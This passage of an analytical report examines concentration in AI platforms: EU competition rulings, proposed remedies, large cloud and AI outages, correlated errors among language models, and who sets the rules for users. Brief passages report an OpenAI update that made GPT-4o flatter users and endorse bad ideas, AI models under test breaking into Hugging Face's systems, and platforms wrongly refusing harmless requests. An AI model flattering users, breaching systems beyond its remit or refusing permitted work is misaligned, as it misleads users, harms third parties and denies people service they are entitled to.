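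The June findings address competition, but they are also part of a wider effort to make Europe less dependent on American technology, according to Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026).

Gatekeepers may have to unbundle their services and make them work with competitors' products, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. The DMA also bars a gatekeeper from using its business customers' private data to compete with them. This could mean that Microsoft can't study the start-up's use of Azure to decide which features to add to Copilot.

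It isn't yet clear how far these rules apply to AI. The DMA covers cloud computing and virtual assistants but has no category for AI models, so much depends on whether the Commission treats services such as Foundry as part of the cloud. The designation of Azure also doesn't directly stop Microsoft from including Copilot in its office suite, because the suite is a different product. The British investigation deals more directly with that kind of bundling. The Commission opened a third EU inquiry alongside the other two to examine whether the DMA's rules suit cloud computing.

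The authorities' main findings so far concern licensing terms and barriers to switching. They support the claim that customers find it expensive to leave much better than the claim that any platform has given rival AI products slower service or routed requests unfairly.

### Possible remedies

#### Equal service

Besanson proposes that the largest suppliers publish their speeds, error rates and usage limits, and give other firms' apps roughly the same service as their own. Auditors would send identical requests through the supplier's app and the public API at the same time, and repeat the test for months. Suppliers could still treat customers differently to prevent abuse or to reward large orders.

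Collecting enough data would be easy. If 1% of requests failed through the app and 1.5% through the API, about 7,700 requests through each would usually be enough to detect the difference. Making the comparison fair is harder, because an app adds its own instructions, searches and stored answers. Auditors also have to decide which of these are ordinary product features and which are advantages that rivals should get too.

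A strict rule requiring the owner to give every app the same quality could make service worse. Suppose the owner in the worked example has eight rivals, each paying 0.04. The most profitable common level is about 0.098, so rivals gain 0.006 while the owner's customers lose 0.094. The model exaggerates this problem because it assumes that a small rival costs as much to serve well as the owner's much larger app. But a real owner could also find it cheaper to slow its own product than to speed up everyone else's.

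Besanson therefore allows some difference, and suggests a tolerance of 0.10 to 0.15 on the same scale. That looks too generous, because in the worked example the gap at the lowest price falls just inside it even though rivals get less than half the quality that the owner's app gets. A percentage limit, such as requiring that rivals' apps get answers no more than 10% slower than the owner's, would be easier to understand and harder to meet with poor service.

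#### Disclosed routing

Under this proposal, a platform would record which models or tools could have handled a request, which one the router picked, and any commercial ties that affected the list. Regulators could ban the owner from regularly choosing its own service when a competitor's is objectively better.

It is hard to judge whether a model is "objectively better" for a request, because the choice also depends on speed and cost. Auditors could take 1,000 requests that Copilot sent to an MAI model, run them again on the other available models, and ask people to judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the MAI answers were usually worse and hardly cheaper, Microsoft would need to justify the router's choices. Answers of about the same quality at half the cost would support those choices.

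If a platform publishes exactly how its router works, outsiders can write requests that steer it, and publishing the full records may expose customers' private data. Platforms could give the detailed records to auditors and publish only the share of requests that went to each company's models.

#### Data portability

The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers move, and from 12 January 2027 it bans switching charges. That should make it easier for the start-up to leave if the service it receives gets worse, though the law can't remove every obstacle to switching. In Besanson's model, easier switching gives the owner a reason to treat the start-up better.

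Rules that go further and make suppliers reveal how to adapt their models can unexpectedly raise prices. Xu and colleagues describe an "openness trap". A supplier may charge a low fee at first because it expects to keep the customer. If it must publish information that makes a rival's model easy to adopt, it can no longer expect that, so it raises its fee while it still has the customer. The higher fee can discourage adaptation by more than the extra openness encourages it.

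The trap can disappear if customers can carry their experience over to another model, because the supplier then finds it harder to keep them. A rule that lets customers take their prompts, test results and agent memory with them therefore carries less of this risk than a rule that requires model makers to publish everything. Xu and colleagues studied complete openness as an extreme case, so milder disclosure rules may not cause the problem.

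#### Rules for restricted models

Besanson would turn his three conditions for a justified restriction into legal duties. The company would have to publish its reasons, let an auditor check whom it had admitted, and describe the technical conditions for wider release. Excluding a competitor for commercial reasons would then count as discrimination.

The duty to admit everyone with a comparable need is the hardest to meet. Hundreds of thousands of organisations could make a reasonable case for access to a cyber model, and each one admitted adds to the risk of a leak or a stolen account. Detailed admission rules could also help criminals prepare a convincing application. A narrower duty might work better. The company would have to give rejected applicants a reason, and a rejected competitor could appeal to someone outside the company.

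#### Breaking up the companies

Separating the platform from the products that compete on it would remove the incentive for foreclosure, but also the benefits of integration. Besanson regards separation as a last resort. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that competition law isn't enough, and that people also need interoperable services and a right to have important decisions reviewed. For the start-up, a right of review could mean an explanation when Microsoft cuts its token limit, and someone independent to hear its complaint.

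All of these remedies are slow except those a company adopts voluntarily. Besanson says antitrust cases usually take 5 to 10 years. The CMA began its cloud investigation in October 2023 and still hasn't imposed rules on Microsoft, while the list of most popular AI models can change completely within a year. Companies could start publishing service and routing figures long before a court case would finish, and those figures would give regulators the evidence they now lack.

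## Does dependence on a few platforms reduce risk or spread it?

The insurer's claims agent uses the same filters, sign-in system and data centres as many of Foundry's other customers, who number more than 100,000. Microsoft can fix a fault in any of these for everyone at once, but its mistakes can affect just as many customers.

### The safety case for a few large operators

Suppose a thief steals access keys from 20 firms and sends three suspicious requests through each account. Each firm may never notice three odd requests among thousands. The platform can see that all 60 came from the same network address and block the thief on every account.

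In January 2025, Microsoft described a similar case in which a group used stolen customer keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service, then sold access along with tools for making harmful images. Microsoft cut off the group's access and got a court's permission to seize a website the group used.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had stopped a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic closed accounts and warned targets during the ten days or so it spent working out the extent of the campaign, but the attackers had already broken into a few of the organisations. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024.

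These reports count the cases that companies found, and nobody knows how many they missed. A rise in the count could mean more misuse or better detection. Companies could provide better evidence by having testers run disguised attacks from ordinary accounts and publishing the share their monitors caught.

A central operator can also withdraw a faulty model quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the updated model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days after finishing its release. If every customer had run a separate copy, some would probably have kept the faulty version for months. But the central release had also exposed a very large number of people to the fault in a few days.

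Inspection is easier when there are few model makers. A regulator with 20 specialists could examine five of them closely, but not 5,000 firms that had each trained their own model. The inspectors' mistakes matter more, though, because any weakness they miss is in thousands of customers' products.

### One fault, many customers

| Date | What failed | How it started | Duration | Who was affected |
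|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–20 October 2025 | Amazon's cloud in Northern Virginia | Automation deleted a database's network addresses | About 14.5 hours | Signal, Slack, Zoom and thousands of other sites and apps |
| 29 October 2025 | Azure Front Door, which delivers web traffic | A faulty configuration change | Over eight hours | Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' sites |
| 3 September 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | No confirmed common cause | Up to about 3.5 hours | Users of the apps and coding tools, and many developers |
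| 29 September 2026 | Foundry and Azure OpenAI in one Swedish region | An update cleared stored account data at a busy time | Almost six hours | Customers using models in that region |
| 30 September–1 October 2026 | Azure's network gateways | Paused updates restarted together | Almost six hours | Customers in 33 regions |

Amazon's outage began when two copies of a program updated the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. One copy had fallen behind and replaced new addresses with old ones. The other then deleted the old addresses, leaving DynamoDB with none. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the program couldn't repair this, and engineers needed more than two and a half hours to restore the addresses.

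Knock-on failures caused the other 12 hours. The system that manages Amazon's servers had lost contact with so many of them that its attempts to reconnect timed out and went back into the queue. New servers then came online before their network settings arrived, and automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because it looked broken. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists Signal, Slack and Zoom among the services affected.

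A firm can spread its work across regions and still depend on one of them without knowing it. Customers who kept a copy of their database in another region could still use that copy. But some users of Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, couldn't run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the software check their sign-in through Northern Virginia.

Microsoft's failure ten days later was global from the start because Front Door is a single worldwide network. InfoQ (2025) puts the disruption at nearly nine hours, and The Stack reports that it affected at least 20 Azure services, including identity management. Microsoft then blocked configuration changes until 5 November while it added safeguards. Amazon similarly switched off its faulty automation worldwide, which protected regions where the fault hadn't yet caused trouble.

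#### When changing models doesn't help

The Swedish failure shows why a large model catalogue offers limited protection. Before a request reaches a model, Azure looks up the customer's account settings. Microsoft's *Azure status history* explains that an update cleared stored copies of those settings during peak hours, and traffic to the lookup system rose to about 20 times normal. Servers ran out of network connections and failed their health checks. Azure restarted them automatically, which put even more load on the others. Engineers ended the loop by changing the health check.

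An insurer that switched from GPT to Claude in the same region would probably have had the same errors. A deployment that lets Microsoft send requests to other regions can reduce this risk, but an insurer that must keep its processing in Sweden can't use that kind of deployment.

The gateway failure the next day occurred after Microsoft's pause on operating system and security updates expired. Many gateways restarted within a short period and overloaded the system that supplied their settings. Updating quickly protects customers from known flaws but gives engineers less time to notice trouble before it spreads. Microsoft plans to fix the problem by resuming paused updates in stages.

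A break-in at a shared supplier can also affect many developers. In July 2026, AI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. A government order can have an even wider effect, as when the US export directive cut off every Fable 5 customer.

#### Three AI services in one morning

Using competing AI services should protect a customer from one company's failure, but on 3 September 2026 three of them had overlapping outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that errors began at about 13:23 UTC for Claude and 13:30 for Grok. ChatGPT's outage began at about 14:43, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed in 34 minutes, though a second disruption followed.

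Claude's and Grok's problems may have had a common cause. Grok's maker, SpaceXAI, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre that also affected partners using its machines. Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic called its problem an "infrastructure issue" and didn't name a supplier. Azure, Amazon and Cloudflare, a large internet network company, reported no major failures at the time.

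The overlap between ChatGPT and Claude could easily have been a coincidence. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives their uptime over 90 days as 99.64% and 99.4%. If their failures were independent, both would be down for

0.36% × 0.6% = 0.00216%

of the time, or about 11 minutes a year. A 34-minute overlap every three years would fit that average. Grok's failure makes coincidence less likely, and Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down together.

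Multi-homing still greatly reduces downtime. At the same rate, a customer with only ChatGPT would lose about 32 hours of service a year. A customer able to switch between ChatGPT and Claude would lose less than four hours, even if shared causes made joint failures 20 times as common as they would be if the two services failed independently.

### When different models make the same mistake

A second model can keep a service running during an outage, but it can correct the first model's mistakes only if it makes different ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, explained why sharing one good tool can be worse than using several poorer ones. In their mathematical model, firms hiring from the same pool of applicants can each rank them with their own recruiter or with a more accurate algorithm available to all. Each firm may do better by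 choosing the algorithm, but if they all do, they share its mistakes and can hire weaker employees overall.

In a simplified example, two firms use the same algorithm, which overlooks a strong applicant 20% of the time, so both firms miss her 20% of the time. Two independent recruiters who each overlook her 25% of the time would both miss her only about 6% of the time.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used three datasets to test whether companies avoid this problem by using different language models.

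| Data | Models | Items | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 multiple-choice questions | When two models were wrong, they chose the same answer 42% of the time; random choice would give 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 multiple-choice questions | 60%, compared with 33% for random choice |
| Job applications | 20 | 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions | Models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction |

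In both leaderboards, models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for whether they came from the same company. This matters for platforms because customers mostly want accurate models.

Some agreement on wrong answers is unsurprising, since one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. A mistake in the answer key can also make good models appear to share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes in a study of 15 small models making rough numerical estimates. It reports that 5.5% of the questions had a possible error in the key, and that removing those questions barely changed the result.

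Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When the firms ranked them with randomly chosen language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably poor candidates, so not all of the 20% were rejected because of a shared mistake.

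The same study also found advantages to firms using similar models. In a version where each firm could hire one person, applicants who found work tended to get jobs they preferred when all the firms used the same model. Firms did best with the latest model from each company, even though those models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random mix, which suggests that accuracy can matter more than variety.

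#### What ten opinions are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors tell you nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always err together. In the main test, r was 0.391, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Ten would also be worth about 2.2, and a hundred only 2.5.

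The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine models with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have scored about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. People disagree about many of these sentences, so the models' agreement may be more reliable on clearer questions.

Suppose the insurer uses a second model to check every answer from the claims agent, and each model is wrong on 5% of 100,000 monthly claims. Both would be wrong on 250 claims if their errors were independent, but on about 2,100 if the errors had a correlation of 0.391. With that correlation, the second model could help the insurer catch about 2,900 of the first one's 5,000 errors, compared with 4,750 if the errors were independent.

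Choosing models from different makers seems to reduce shared errors only a little. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 vision-language models were worth fewer than three independent voters. The correlation in correctness was 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. In the numerical study, small models from the same family were no more alike than those from different families.

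A large catalogue of models is more useful when developers can identify the right answer by some means other than a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models' majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, below the best model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Looking up the law would help developers choose between the models' answers, just as running tests helps them choose between pieces of code.

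### A map of the AI supply chain

The reach of an outage or shared error depends on how many organisations rely on the same few suppliers. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, built the most detailed public map of these relationships. They started with 36 model makers and searched Google for news of their deals and partnerships in each month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom from the more than 13,000 documents they found.

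The researchers then merged different names for the same organisation, removed organisations that appeared only once or twice, and combined repeated reports of a link within a month. That left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. In a check of 50 links, 45 were correct, one had an error and four could no longer be checked. This is good evidence that most recorded links are real, but it can't show how many are missing.

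| Measure | What a high score means | Highest-ranked organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Many links | Google, Nvidia, Microsoft |
| Betweenness | Often on the shortest path between two others | Google, Nvidia, Microsoft |
| PageRank | Links from other well-connected organisations | OpenAI, Nvidia, Google |
| Two-step reach | Many organisations within two links downstream | Nvidia, Google, Microsoft |
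| SpringRank, supply links only | Close to the start of the supply chain | TSMC, Groq, Crusoe |
| Links between clusters | Connections to otherwise separate groups | Google, OpenAI, Microsoft |

Microsoft is near the top on most measures, but chip makers and computing suppliers rank highest when the ranking accounts for the direction of supply. Among relationships involving AI chips and computing, Nvidia had the most partners outside its own cluster, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. Cen and colleagues treat organisations that connect many clusters as possible chokepoints.

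The number of partners a company has doesn't show how easily those partners could replace it. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, ranks only eighth, with 27 partners. But Nvidia and AMD both rely on it to make their advanced AI chips, so a long stoppage there could do more damage than the loss of a company with more partners.

The top tenth of companies hold 80% of the recorded links between companies. By another measure, based on the sum of the squares of companies' shares of these links, the whole network is as concentrated as one made up of 51 equal-sized companies. The equivalent number is 28 for models and 18 for chips and computing. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue would probably be more concentrated than links.

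The paper concludes that concentration is rising even as more organisations join, but the evidence is mixed. The share held by the top tenth of companies has generally risen since late 2023, but so has the equivalent number of equal-sized companies, which by the paper's own definition means a more even spread. Both can rise in a growing network because the top tenth comes to include more companies.

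The method also favours the companies it started with. All 15 of the best-connected organisations were among the original 36. Public documents leave out private contracts, and the searches were in English with the location set to San Francisco, so the map probably misses many suppliers elsewhere. Famous partnerships also get more coverage. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, and each month can add new links between them. Starting the search from chip makers, hospitals or banks instead would show whether the same companies are still the best connected.

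### Who sets the rules for users?

The companies that run these services also decide what people may do with them, which Marciniak calls "private governance". A company's terms can determine which research it allows, how long it keeps data, what content it accepts and when it closes an account. The risk to users is greatest when a service is important and hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and users have no effective way to challenge them.

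A small change to a widely used platform can affect many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025. If a new rule caused it to wrongly refuse a request from one user in a thousand, more than 800,000 people a week would be affected, and most of them wouldn't know whether the rule was new. Defaults can also have wide effects, since software chooses the model for most Microsoft 365 Copilot queries.

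In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The case supports the argument that a platform can stop a use it considers harmful. But journalists had exposed the use, and Microsoft decided on the penalty without a court or regulator. The Guardian's sources also said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, so a suspension can be less effective when other suppliers are available.

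Competition gives ordinary users a similar way out. Someone whose harmless question ChatGPT refuses can try Claude or Gemini within a minute. A firm whose agents are built around one supplier's tools can't switch as easily. Switching also helps only if the rivals' rules differ. Researchers could test this by sending the same harmless but sensitive questions to every leading model and counting how many they all refuse.

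Open-weight models protect users better against losing an account or a change of terms, but they trail the best closed models by some months, and the largest ones need chips that many users would have to rent from the same cloud companies. They also make similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found in their Hugging Face data, which covered open models. When people run a model privately, its maker can't detect misuse or cut off their access.

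Public oversight can limit a company's power without giving attackers more places to go. Besides a right of review, Marciniak proposes assessments of how AI affects people's rights, and public research capacity independent of the companies it studies. The paper explains how companies could harm users' rights but doesn't measure how often they do. Under existing law, a user can't simply invoke the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights against a company that closes an account, because the Charter binds EU institutions, and governments when they apply EU law.
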